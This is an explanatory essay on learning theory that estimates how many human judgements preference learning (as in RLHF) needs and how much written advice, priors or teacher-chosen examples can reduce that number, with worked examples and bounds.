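# Whether background advice reduces the human feedback needed to learn preferences

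## What is being asked, and how many judgements does a preference take without advice?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their answers about particular cases. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train the language models behind chat assistants. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences among outputs and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model to favour outputs that the reward model scores highly. RLHF emerged as a way to tackle problems that are hard to specify, and Lambert attributes much of this difficulty to individual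 preferences that people often cannot express.

Suppose a firm wants an assistant that answers customers' letters the way its own staff would. A member of staff could read several thousand draft replies and mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. Or she could write a page on what makes a reply acceptable (it deals with the complaint before it offers a discount, it never promises a delivery date) and then mark some replies. Each mark is a judgement, which is one person's answer about one case. The page is advice, which is general information about the preference that the learner receives separately from any judgement. Principles, a specification or a list of relevant features also count as advice.

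The page presumably saves some marking. How much depends on how many marks the learner would have needed without it. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs, gives a fairly exact figure for that number.

### Judgements, training examples and hours

Claims that a method needs "less human feedback" often fail to distinguish between the number of human judgements, the number of training examples of any origin, and the hours of human work, even though one can fall while another rises.

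*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports an RLHF algorithm that needs fewer than 20,000 labelled comparisons to match what a conventional one achieves with 200,000. A reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated all the choices. The tenfold reduction therefore applies to human judgements only to the extent that people answer as the simulator does.

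A single training example can also take several judgements to produce. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a common way of making comparison data: draw N replies from a model, pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. In one of their experiments, 2,048 pairs made with N = 16 gave a reward model as accurate as four times as many pairs (8,192) made with N = 2. But finding the best of 16 in a knockout takes 15 comparisons, so the smaller set needs 30,720 comparisons and the larger one 8,192. (Pukdee and colleagues say finding the best takes at most log₂N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout, not the N − 1 comparisons it requires.) A person might still pick the best of 16 pictures at a glance, as they suggest, so the time needed might not follow the number of comparisons. The experiment didn't measure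 human time, because a reward model did the picking.

The time each judgement takes also varies a good deal. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, mention medical assistance, where each label may take expert knowledge and careful thought. Learning theory counts judgements, so estimating the hours required also means knowing how long each judgement takes.

### A preference over 100 features

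The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2019) adapts it to turn several people's judgements on individual examples into one general policy for an AI system. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) states its definitions for an analyst who watches someone choose between plans that pay out over time.

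The hypothesis class H is the set of candidate preferences that the learner considers possible. The error tolerance ε is the share of cases on which the learned preference may disagree with the true one. When cases are drawn at random, an unlucky draw can mislead any learner, and the failure probability δ caps how often that may happen. Sample complexity is the number of judgements needed to reach a stated ε and δ. It can depend on whether the cases are drawn at random (passive learning) or composed or selected by the learner (active learning).

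Suppose replies differ in 100 yes/no features, such as "apologises", "gives a contact name" or "stays under 200 words". A reply is acceptable if it has every feature in a required set, and the learner must work out which features are in that set. Each feature is either in or out, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The learner is given the form of this rule, which is already a lot of information. "Without advice" here means only that it is told nothing about which features matter.

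Assume for now that the person never makes a mistake, and that the cases are drawn at random from the same stream of replies to which the learned preference will later be applied. The learner collects m judgements and picks any candidate that agrees with all of them. At least one does, because the true required set is among the candidates. But a bad candidate, one that disagrees with the truth on more than a share ε of replies, may also agree with all m judgements by luck.

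Consider a single bad candidate. Each random reply exposes it with a probability above ε, so it survives one reply with a probability below 1 − ε, and m independent replies with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. That quantity is never larger than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, and the chance that any of them survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

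m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If ε and δ are both 0.05, then ln(1/δ) is 3.0. The other term, ln|H|, is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. Dividing their sum by ε and rounding up gives 1,447 judgements.

Of the 1,447 judgements given by the formula, 1,386 come from the size of the class and about 60 from the 95% confidence requirement. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would add fewer than 80. Each further feature doubles the number of candidates and adds about 14 judgements. Tightening the error tolerance has a much larger effect, raising the count to 7,232 at ε = 0.01. Advice that correctly rules out candidates reduces the ln|H| term, which accounts for nearly all the judgements here.

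The tolerance has a weakness that more judgements cannot fix. It measures only how often the learner is wrong on randomly drawn replies. Suppose an acceptable reply must have ten features, and each feature appears independently in half of all replies. Then only one reply in 1,024 is acceptable, and a learner that rejects everything is wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time. That is well within the tolerance, but the learner is useless. A learner can also stay within the tolerance while misjudging rare replies that do serious harm.

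### When people's answers are noisy

People misread, change their minds and disagree with colleagues, so there may be no candidate that agrees with every answer, and even the true required set may contradict some answers. The learner then has to estimate how often each candidate disagrees with the answers and choose the one that disagrees least.

Call a candidate's disagreement rate the share of cases on which it contradicts the person's recorded answer. If the rate that the learner observes lies within ε/2 of the true rate for every candidate in the class, then the candidate with the lowest observed rate is at most ε worse than the best one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of a larger miss at no more than 2e^(−mε²/2) for any one candidate. Adding this up over the class and capping the total at δ gives

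m ≥ (2/ε²)(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)).

For the 100 features, with the same ε and δ, that is 800 × 73.0, or about 58,400 judgements, forty times as many as without noise.

The reason is the change from 1/ε to 1/ε². Without noise, a single contradiction rules out a candidate, and the first contradiction of a bad candidate appears after about 1/ε cases. With noise, the learner may have to distinguish a disagreement rate of 30% from one of 35%. The random error in a measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases, so distinguishing two rates that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases.

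But 58,400 is the price of assuming nothing at all about the noise, and people's errors may be better behaved than that. Suppose the person answers wrongly on each case with a fixed chance η, independently of every other case. To separate the truth from a bad candidate, only the cases on which the two differ matter, and on those the answers favour the truth in a proportion of 1 − η to η. The counting argument then goes through almost as before (with a Chernoff bound in place of the single contradiction) and gives

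m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(√(1−η) − √η)²).

With no errors, the figure is 1,447, as before. It rises to 3,616 when one answer in ten is wrong, which is far below 58,400, and to about 71,600 when four in ten are wrong.

The last figure, 71,600 judgements, is larger than the 58,400 needed when nothing is assumed because the two formulas guarantee different things. The 58,400 judgements are enough to find a candidate that predicts the person's recorded answers almost as well as any candidate can. If four answers in ten are wrong, such a candidate may still disagree with the true preference on a quarter of cases. The 71,600 judgements secure agreement with the preference itself. Anyone quoting a number of noisy judgements has to say which of these is the goal. As η approaches one half, where the answers are coin tosses, the number of judgements needed to learn the preference itself grows without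 limit.

### Random cases against chosen cases

Without noise, 100 well-chosen questions give a better result than 1,447 random ones. The learner starts with a reply that has all 100 features, which is acceptable whatever the required set may be. It removes the first feature and asks whether the reply is still acceptable. The feature is in the required set only if the answer is no. The learner then puts that feature back and repeats the test with each of the others. After 100 questions it knows the required set exactly, with no chance of failure.

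Any learner needs at least log₂|H| yes/no questions in the worst case to identify one preference among |H| candidates, because k answers can come out in at most 2ᵏ ways and so can separate at most 2ᵏ candidates. For 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, that is 100 questions.

This limit is a minimum, and some preferences take far more questions to learn. If exactly one of 1,024 possible replies is acceptable, the limit is 10 questions. But asking about a reply rules out only that reply, unless it happens to be the acceptable one, so the worst case is 1,023 questions. Choosing which questions to ask helps when some question splits the remaining candidates into large groups.

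In the running example, random cases require many more judgements because the learner could have predicted most of the answers. The simplest learner starts with all 100 features on its list of requirements and removes a feature whenever it sees an acceptable reply that lacks it. Suppose that no feature is actually required, and that nine in ten random replies have every feature, so the learner already predicts that they are acceptable. The rest lack exactly one feature, with each feature missing equally often. A feature then stays on the list until the learner sees the one reply in a thousand that lacks it, and the learner's expected error reaches 5% only after 693 replies.

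In the general theory, the number of random cases needed depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of cases on which the candidates can between them produce every possible pattern of answers. The VC dimension is 100 in the running example, because every pattern of yes and no on the hundred replies that each lack exactly one feature fits exactly one required set. Chase and Prasad quote the best achievable rate for random cases, which is proportional to (VC dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε. Every learner therefore faces the factor of 1/ε on some streams of random cases, whereas the number of chosen questions stays at 100 whatever the value of ε.

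Noise narrows the advantage. If one answer in ten is wrong, the learner can ask each of the 100 questions 11 times and take the majority answer. This keeps the chance of any wrong majority under 5% and takes 1,100 answers, compared with 3,616 on random cases. It assumes that the errors in repeated answers are independent. A person who misreads a reply will probably misread it again, so the 11 answers may have to come from 11 people.

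Inventing questions can also be impractical, because a reply with every feature but one may not exist or may read like nonsense. For example, a reply cannot always explain every step in under 200 words. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) note in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that methods that invent their own questions are often criticised because the questions can be uninterpretable, but they point to text classification as evidence that artificial examples can work. In a more limited method, the learner receives random unlabelled cases and chooses which ones to send to a person. Chase and Prasad examine both methods for models of choice over time and find that even a naive learner free to compose any question does much better than one that picks from a stream.

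### Comparisons, and rewards that add up features

Developers of language models mostly ask people which of two replies is better, since relative judgements tend to be easier and more reliable than absolute scores. To model these comparisons, the running example needs a preference that comes in degrees. Each of d features now has a weight, and a reply's reward is the sum of the weights of the features it has. A clear answer can then make up for a missing apology, which the required-set rule did not allow.

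The usual account of how people answer is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that the probability of preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When two replies have equal rewards, each wins half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the better reply wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 it wins 95%. Noise in this model is largest when the two replies are closest in reward. This matches experience and causes most of the difficulty.

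Weights can take any value, so the class has infinitely many members and the VC dimension must replace ln|H| as the measure of its size. Chase and Prasad cite a proof that the VC dimension for weighted sums of T terms lies between T − 1 and T + 1. It therefore grows linearly with the number of features, as ln|H| did for the required sets. For comparisons without noise, Ge and colleagues derive a matching count, of the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε random pairs. With d = 100 and the usual tolerances, this is about 2,060, multiplied by a constant that such results don't specify.

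The same dependence on d holds with Bradley–Terry noise, though error is measured differently. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, measure the squared error in the predicted reward gap, averaged over the pairs that people compared. The best rate that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the comparisons needed for the same accuracy, and halving the typical error in a reward gap takes four times as many. Yao and colleagues also note that a comparison carries at most one bit of information, so the log₂ limit on yes/no questions applies to comparisons too. Language models' feature spaces have thousands of dimensions or more, which is why they study preferences that depend on only a few of those dimensions.

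Predicting reward gaps on average is easier than getting every ranking right, because near-ties take many answers to rank. To find out with 95% confidence which of two replies people prefer, by asking about that pair alone, takes about 8 answers when the reward gap is 3 and about 2,400 when it is 0.1 (arithmetic from Hoeffding's inequality). For any noise that rises smoothly to a coin toss as the gap closes, including Bradley–Terry, Ge and colleagues construct a stream of cases from which no learner recovers the true ranking efficiently. The stream repeats one nearly tied pair, and the number of answers needed grows exponentially in 1/ε. One can fairly object that the ranking of two replies matters little when people can hardly tell them apart. The result also depends on the stream. Ge and colleagues show that when the pairs are spread widely enough for near-ties to be rare, the number of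 answers needed again grows only polynomially.

Choosing the questions also helps here, up to a point. Without noise, Ge and colleagues find the weights by bisection. Each comparison roughly halves the range of possible values for one weight, so the total for d features is of the order of d × log(√d/ε), where ε is now the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. For 100 features and a distance of 0.05, the expression in their proof gives about 660 questions, taking the constant as one and the logarithm to base 2. With noise, they repeat each question and take the majority answer. The number of repetitions grows with 1/(p − ½)², where p is the chance of a correct answer at the smallest gap that matters. On their scale, where rewards run from 0 to 1, Bradley–Terry noise makes that factor roughly 630,000 for the same 100 features. Bisection keeps selecting near-ties, which works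 well only when answers are reliable. Fitting the model to all the answers jointly needs far fewer of them, because each comparison then informs many weights at once.

Some questions should still go to near-ties. Zhao and Jun consider a learner that must identify the preferred option in every pair in a fixed collection. Earlier methods ask about the pairs whose estimated reward gap is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun point out that even a wide range of plausible gaps is harmless if it lies entirely on one side of zero, since the winner is then already clear. Their method gives priority to pairs whose winner is still in doubt, and it needed fewer labels than existing methods in their tests on real and synthetic preference data.

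For language models, the reported savings from choosing which comparisons to ask about are substantial but well short of the gap between 1/ε and log(1/ε). In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) get comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. The tenfold figure from Asghari and colleagues comes from a system that samples sixteen replies to each prompt from a 9-billion-parameter model and requests a judgement on the pair over which an ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, disagrees most. Only part of the gain comes from the choice of pairs, because the system also updates the language model after every 64 answers, while the baseline collects all its comparisons from the starting model, which stays fixed during collection. Asghari and colleagues report that the continual updating brings large gains by itself.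 They also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates a two-parameter curve well beyond the 200,000 prompts on which they trained.

All of these counts assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes the people answering. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, study what happens when it doesn't. They show that the model fits when the winning and losing replies to a prompt arise independently. It may well fail when, for example, someone produces the better reply by editing the worse one. When the model fails, training converges on the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's choices, and more data cannot improve on that approximation.

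They test this on synthetic preferences over 16 items with a small neural network. When the model holds, going from 128 comparisons to 131,072 lowers the average error in the predicted choice probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When it fails, the same increase lowers the error from 10.2 to 6.6 points. Even when the model holds, the thousandfold increase in comparisons reduces the error only by a factor of 2.5, whereas under a square-root law the error would fall by a factor of 32. The textbook rates therefore look like a poor guide to how an actual network improves over this range.

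Pukdee and colleagues also identify two factors besides the size of the class that affect how many judgements are needed. One is the margin, the gap in reward between the replies. When the margin is wide, even a rough estimate can rank the replies correctly. The other is connectivity, which measures how well the training pairs cover the distinctions that matter in later use. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on the test set of one, UltraFeedback, which consists of general instruction-following comparisons. Training on UltraFeedback gave 82.2% accuracy. Training on the two safety-focused datasets gave 74.0% and 74.8%, although their margins were nearly as large. One of the two had a tenth of UltraFeedback's connectivity. The number of judgements needed can therefore depend a good deal on which cases they cover.

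Nobody has a settled figure for how large d is for human preferences. The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* applies an older bound on recovering a reward from recorded expert behaviour. It calculates 20 billion recordings if human values have 1,000 features and about 200 times fewer if they have 10, and concludes that values are learnable only if they are low-dimensional. The inference is shaky because the bound gives a sufficient number of recordings, which the post treats as a necessary number. (Whether behaviour alone can reveal a preference at all is a separate problem.) A commenter makes the better point that a language model may represent goodness along a single direction among its internal variables, but that direction works only because the model already understands a great deal about what it refers to. A learner that has the concept of rudeness needs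 judgements only to find out how much rudeness counts, while one that lacks the concept must learn it from the same judgements.

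## How many judgements can correct advice save?

Suppose that before any marking starts, the member of staff lists ten features and correctly tells the learner that no others matter. She doesn't say which of the ten a reply must have. The learner can ignore the other ninety, so the number of possible required sets falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and ln|H| falls from 69.3 to 6.9. The noise-free formula then gives (6.9 + 3.0)/0.05, or 199 judgements, down from 1,447. The other counts fall for the same reason.

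| How the learner gets its judgements | No advice | Told which ten features matter |
|---|---|---|
| Random cases, no wrong answers | 1,447 | 199 |
| Random cases, one answer in ten wrong | 3,616 | 497 |
| Random cases, nothing assumed about the noise | 58,400 | 8,500 |
| Chosen cases, no wrong answers | 100 | 10 |
| Chosen cases, one answer in ten wrong | 1,100 | 70 |

When cases are random, the advice removes nine-tenths of the features but only about 86% of the judgements, because the part of the count needed for 95% confidence stays the same. When the learner chooses the cases and the judgements contain errors, the advice removes 94% of the judgements, because a learner with only ten questions to ask can repeat each one 7 times instead of 11 and still keep the risk that any majority answer is wrong under 5%.

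Advice could go further and name the required set itself. The class would then have one member and ln|H| would be zero, yet the formula would still give 60 judgements. The learner needs those 60 to check the advice, and would need none if it took the advice on trust. *Product distribution learning with imperfect advice* (Bhattacharyya, John and colleagues, 2025) studies a problem in which the data needed for checking grows with the number of variables. The learner sees draws of d independent yes/no variables, with no judgements attached, and must estimate how often each variable comes up yes. Without advice it needs on the order of d/ε² draws, where ε is the allowed distance between the learned distribution and the true one. If it is given the exact frequencies but cannot assume they are right, it still needs on the order of √d/ε² draws. In the running example, by contrast, checking takes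 60 judgements whether there are ten features or ten thousand.

### The saving depends on the learner without advice

The advice saves 1,248 judgements when compared with the 1,447 for a learner that picks any set of required features that agrees with the judgements, including sets of sixty or ninety. Suppose the learner instead always picks the smallest set that agrees. If at most ten features matter, the true set has at most ten features and agrees with every judgement, so the learner never picks a larger one. The only wrong sets it could pick are therefore those with ten features or fewer. There are about 1.9 × 10¹³ sets of ten features or fewer, and the natural logarithm of that number is 30.6, so the counting argument gives (30.6 + 3.0)/0.05, or 672 judgements.

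This learner receives no advice, and it doesn't need the limit of ten as an input. If the true list turns out to be long, the earlier guarantee of 1,447 still applies. The advice saves 473 judgements compared with this baseline.

The baseline for chosen questions also falls if the learner tests features in groups. The learner can remove many features from a reply at once and ask whether the reply is still acceptable. If it is, none of the removed features is required. If it isn't, the learner halves the group and asks again, finding one required feature after at most seven halvings. Finding ten required features and confirming that there are no more takes at most 81 questions, compared with 100 for testing the features one by one. Advice that lowers the number of questions to 10 then saves 71 questions rather than 90.

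The difference between two of these counts is only an estimate of the saving, because each formula for random cases gives a number of judgements that is enough, and fewer may do. But Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues prove that on the hardest streams, the number of judgements needed grows at least in proportion to the number of features.

On easier streams, the advice can save anywhere from none to all of the judgements. In one stream from the previous section, no feature is required and each is missing from one reply in a thousand. The simple learner that starts with every feature on its list needed 693 replies. With the advice, its list starts with ten features, so it wrongly rejects one reply in a hundred. That is already within the 5% tolerance, so it needs no judgements and the advice saves all 693. The learner that prefers short lists starts with an empty list, which is correct for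 this stream, so the advice saves it nothing.

Any claim about how much feedback a set of principles saved therefore needs a description of the learner that didn't have them, because a poor baseline makes ordinary advice look valuable.

### What k bits can save on random cases

There are 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to pick ten features out of 100, so naming the ten takes about 44 bits. When the cases are random, there is an upper limit on how many judgements k bits of advice can save, whatever the advice is about and however the learner uses it.

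The proof is a simulation. Take any advised learner that needs m judgements. When it receives the right k-bit string, it reaches an error of at most ε/2, except with probability δ/2. (Holding it to half the tolerance raises its own count somewhat, but not the order of magnitude.) Now build a learner that receives no advice:

1. It collects m judgements on random cases.
2. It runs the advised learner on those same judgements once for each of the 2ᵏ possible strings, which gives 2ᵏ candidate preferences. One of the strings is the right one, so at least one candidate is good.
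3. It collects n further judgements on fresh cases and keeps the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

The last step needs fresh cases because every candidate was fitted to the first batch, where a bad one may look perfect. A Chernoff bound puts the chance that a particular bad candidate, with an error above ε, does as well as the good one on the fresh cases at no more than e^(−0.086εn). Summing over 2ᵏ candidates and capping the total at δ/2 gives

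n ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (0.086ε).

The unadvised learner thus needs only n more judgements than the advised one, so k bits of advice can save at most n judgements, where n is of the order of (k + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The fresh cases are unnecessary when the advised learner picks any candidate that agrees with every judgement, as in the running example. Pooling the candidates from all the strings multiplies the size of the class by at most 2ᵏ, which adds at most k ln 2/ε judgements. Each bit of advice can therefore save at most about 14 judgements at ε = 0.05 and about 69 at ε = 0.01. Without assumptions about the noise, 1/ε becomes 1/ε² as before, and the limit is of the order of k/ε². With the constants of the earlier formula, this is about 555 judgements per bit at ε = 0.05. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a count of the same form, (log N)/ε², for picking one of N candidate distributions.

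For the 44 bits that name ten features, the noise-free ceiling on the saving is about 610 judgements. The saving of 473 is below this ceiling. The saving of 1,248 is far above it, which is possible only because the learner that needs 1,447 judgements was using them poorly. The 44 bits also save less than they could because the learner must still find out which of the ten features are required. With about the same number of bits, the member of staff could have named the required features, leaving nothing to learn.

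True, informative advice can save far fewer judgements than the ceiling allows, as preferences over time show. When a person may give each of T periods any weight, the VC dimension is about T. Suppose the learner is told that later payoffs always count for less. For 100 periods, this advice rules out all but one of the 100! possible orderings of the weights, which amounts to about 525 bits of information. Yet Chase and Prasad prove that the bounds on the VC dimension remain T − 1 and T + 1, so the advice saves almost no judgements on the hardest streams.

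If the learner knows that the weights follow one of the three standard forms in economics (exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting), the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of T. Identifying the right form takes less than two bits, but nearly all of the saving comes from already having the list of three, so it doesn't breach the ceiling. By the simulation argument, a learner with the list and no advice could try all three forms with about twenty extra judgements. The number of bits needed to give advice always depends on what the learner already considers possible, and a good list of possibilities provides much of the benefit without any advice.

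### Computing time

The simulation takes a lot of computing time. Trying every way to pick ten features out of 100, at a millisecond each, would take about 550 years. A lemma in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016) uses the same method, running a learner on every possible advice string, testing the results on random inputs and keeping the best. That paper deals with computing time, which grows by a factor of 2ᵃ for *a* bits of advice.

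The learner that prefers short lists faces a milder form of the problem. Every rejected reply must lack at least one feature on the list, so the learner is looking for the smallest set of features that accounts for all the rejections, which is the minimum set cover problem. Goldman and Kearns (1992) point out in *On the Complexity of Teaching* that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly, but that a fast greedy method comes within a logarithmic factor of the smallest answer. In the running example that factor is about seven, so the greedy method could return a list of seventy features where ten would do. For lists of seventy features, the formula again gives 1,447 judgements. The greedy method may well do better on real data, but the guarantee of 672 holds only for the slow search. Once the learner knows which ten features matter, it has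 only 1,024 lists to check, which any computer can do immediately. Compared with a learner that has to finish in a reasonable time, then, the advice may save more than 473 judgements.

Cryptography provides the extreme case. A pseudorandom function family is a set of functions, each selected by a secret key, whose outputs no feasible computation can distinguish from coin tosses. No efficient learner can learn a class of rules that contains such a family. Suppose a function from such a family, with a 128-bit key, decided which replies were acceptable. Anyone who had the key could predict every judgement. Without the key, about 1,800 random judgements would be enough in principle to learn the function to within 5%, by the counting formula, but no practical learner could do much better than guess, however many judgements it saw.

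People's preferences are presumably not built like ciphers. But the ceiling assumes that a learner without advice has unlimited computing time. For practical learners, k bits of advice may save far more than k/ε judgements.

### Why the ceiling fails for chosen cases

The number of chosen yes/no questions that k bits of advice replace can be far from k, even though each answer carries at most one bit. In the running example the two numbers are roughly similar, since 44 bits replace 71 questions.

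Suppose that 1,024 replies are possible and exactly one is forbidden. Finding it can take 1,023 questions, as finding a single acceptable reply did in the previous section, but ten bits of advice are enough to identify it. Doubling the number of possible replies adds one bit to the advice and 1,024 questions to the search, so bits don't replace questions at a fixed rate.

The second step of the simulation fails if the learner chooses its own cases. With random cases, all 2ᵏ runs of the advised learner can share one set of judgements, because the cases don't depend on the advice. A learner that chooses its cases will ask different questions under different advice. If told that reply 37 is forbidden, for example, it might ask about reply 37 to make sure. Running it on all 1,024 advice strings would then mean asking about every reply.

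The example also depends on requiring a perfect answer. If the replies are equally common and the learner may be wrong on 5% of them, it can accept every reply without questions or advice, because it will be wrong on only one in 1,024. Advice about a rare exception saves a great many questions if the learner must get that exception right, but none if the allowed error rate already covers it. A rule such as "never promise a delivery date" may matter in this way, because few draft replies would break it and so few judgements would reveal it, yet a single reply that broke it could be costly.

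### What a teacher's examples can carry

So far either chance or the learner has picked the cases. Goldman and Kearns instead study a helpful teacher who knows the true candidate and picks the cases. They define the teaching dimension of a class as the smallest number of judged cases with which such a teacher can always single out the true candidate, whichever it is. The cases must work for every learner that picks a candidate consistent with what it has seen, so the teacher and learner cannot agree on a code in which the choice of cases identifies the answer.

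Goldman and Kearns prove that to teach a list of requirements, a teacher needs one more case than there are required features, or as many cases as there are features in all, if that is fewer. If ten of 100 features are required, the teacher needs eleven cases. The first is an acceptable reply with only the ten required features. The other ten are unacceptable replies, each missing a different required feature.

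After the acceptable reply, the learner knows that none of the other ninety features is required. This leaves the same 1,024 candidates as the advice "only these ten features matter", so one judged case has narrowed the choice as much as a sentence that took 44 bits. The answer itself still provides at most one bit, and the rest of the information comes from the teacher's choice of that reply. A collection of hand-picked examples therefore contains advice as well as judgements, and a comparison that counts the examples only as judgements leaves out the advice.

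*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) gives an even simpler case. Suppose a reply is acceptable up to a certain length, and the learner must find that limit to within an error of ε. A teacher needs two examples, one just inside the limit and one just outside, however small ε is. According to the paper, a learner that chooses its own questions has to find the limit by bisection, so the number of questions it needs grows with log(1/ε).

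Examples are an inefficient way to show that something is absent. Goldman and Kearns add to the forbidden-reply class a candidate under which nothing is forbidden. If this candidate is the true one, the teacher has to show all 1,024 replies, since any reply she left out might be the forbidden one. The teaching dimension is then 1,024, although the VC dimension is 1. Telling the learner that something is forbidden removes only one of the 1,025 candidates, but it reduces the teaching dimension to 1, because the teacher then only has to show the forbidden reply. Goldman and Kearns prove that whenever a class is as hard to teach as its size allows, removing one suitable candidate makes the rest teachable with one example.

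The same difficulty arises when a reply can be acceptable in several ways. Suppose there are three non-overlapping lists of ten features, and a reply is acceptable if it has every feature on at least one list. Goldman and Kearns show that a teacher needs at most 33 examples, provided the learner knows that there are three lists. They stress this condition because a teacher can use examples to make the learner add a list, but not to limit the number of lists. Without that limit, the learner must consider whether each reply that fails all three lists satisfies a fourth. There are 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 replies that lack exactly one feature from each list, and the teacher must show that each is unacceptable. Adding one acceptable reply for each list brings the total to 1,003 examples (calculated here, not by Goldman and Kearns). Telling the learner that "there are only three kinds of acceptable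 reply" replaces 970 of them.

Jackson and Tomkins build this kind of remark into the theory in *A Computational Model of Teaching*, an early formal treatment of advice in the sense used here. They let the teacher add a small amount of "trusted information" to the examples. Goldman and Kearns say this information might include, for instance, the number of lists.

The teaching dimension is also a lower bound on the number of questions a learner needs when it chooses them itself, because any series of questions that identifies the true candidate could also serve as a teacher's examples. The learner may need many more questions than this. When exactly one reply is forbidden, a teacher needs one example, but a learner alone may need 1,023 questions. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) cites a result by Hegedüs that the number of questions is close to a related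 measure, the extended teaching dimension. This is the number of judged cases needed to narrow the class to at most one candidate under any pattern of answers, including patterns that no candidate fits. In the forbidden-reply example, the hardest pattern is the one in which every answer is "acceptable", and it also requires 1,023 cases.

A learner's own preferences among candidates can also reduce the number of examples it needs. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes learners that rank all the candidates in advance and pick the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The teacher then has to rule out only the other candidates that rank at least as high as the truth. If the learner prefers short lists of requirements, the teacher can leave out the acceptable reply and show only the ten unacceptable ones. Chen and colleagues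 also find that, as long as the ranking stays fixed, the teacher gains nothing by adapting the examples to the learner's progress.

### Advice that makes some candidates more plausible

Most real advice, such as "customers care mainly about these ten things", makes some candidates more plausible than others without ruling any out. Learning theory represents such advice with a prior, a set of weights over the hypothesis class that add up to one and that the learner fixes before seeing any judgement.

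The counting argument needs one change. Until now every bad candidate had the same share of the failure probability δ. Give each candidate h a share in proportion to its weight P(h) instead, so that the shares still add up to δ. Requiring a bad candidate's chance of survival, e^(−εm), to be no more than δP(h) gives

m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

This is the Occam bound with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. If all the weights are equal, each is 1/|H| and the two formulas are the same. If a learner picks the candidate with the greatest weight among those that fit all the judgements, its choice has at least the weight of the true candidate, so the bound can use the true candidate's weight. The name comes from *Occam's razor* (Blumer and colleagues, 1987), which proved that a fast method for finding a nearly smallest hypothesis that fits the data is enough for efficient learning. That result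 uses the size of a hypothesis instead of its weight, but the two are closely related, because a candidate of weight 2⁻ᵇ takes about b bits to describe in a code designed for that prior.

The preference for short lists can now be expressed as a prior that gives each of the 101 possible lengths the same total weight, divided equally among the lists of that length. Learning a true list of three features then takes 393 judgements, a list of ten takes 762 and a list of fifty takes 1,488. The last figure exceeds 1,447 because giving more weight to some candidates leaves less for others. The figure for ten is 90 more than the earlier 672, but the learner can now calculate a guarantee from the length of the list it has found, without knowing how long the true list is.

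Hedged advice can save about as many judgements as firm advice. Suppose the member of staff says that each of the ten features is probably required and that any other feature probably isn't, and the learner turns this into chances of 80% and 2%. If eight of the ten are required and nothing else is, the bound gives 197 judgements, compared with 199 for firm advice that only these ten matter. The learner also hasn't ruled out the other ninety features, which will matter a good deal if the advice is wrong.

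When cases are random, advice that multiplies the true candidate's weight by 2ᵏ lowers this form of the bound by k ln 2/ε judgements, the same as the noise-free ceiling.

The PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a learner that assigns weights to many candidates after seeing the judgements. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's final weights and its prior, so this term depends only on how far the judgements have moved the weights from the prior.

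### A thousand words of principles

The ceiling gives a rough limit on how many judgements a written document could replace. A thousand-word document in English has about 6,000 characters, counting spaces. For a reader who knows the language well, each character carries about one bit, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so the document carries about 6,000 bits. At 14 judgements a bit, it could replace on the order of 80,000 random judgements at ε = 0.05 if nobody answers wrongly. If nothing is assumed about the noise, the figure is about 3.3 million.

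These are upper limits, and a typical page may save far fewer judgements, because most of the bits in a text go into its wording. Naming ten features out of 100 takes 44 bits if the learner has a numbered list of them. Writing out the same ten in phrases of thirty characters each takes about 300 bits. That raises the limit to over 4,000 judgements, but the saving is still 473. A document also cannot save more judgements than the learner would have needed without it. For a preference as simple as the running example, even the best thousand words could save a learner that favours short lists no more than a few hundred judgements. They could save 80,000 only if they described a preference complicated enough to need that many.

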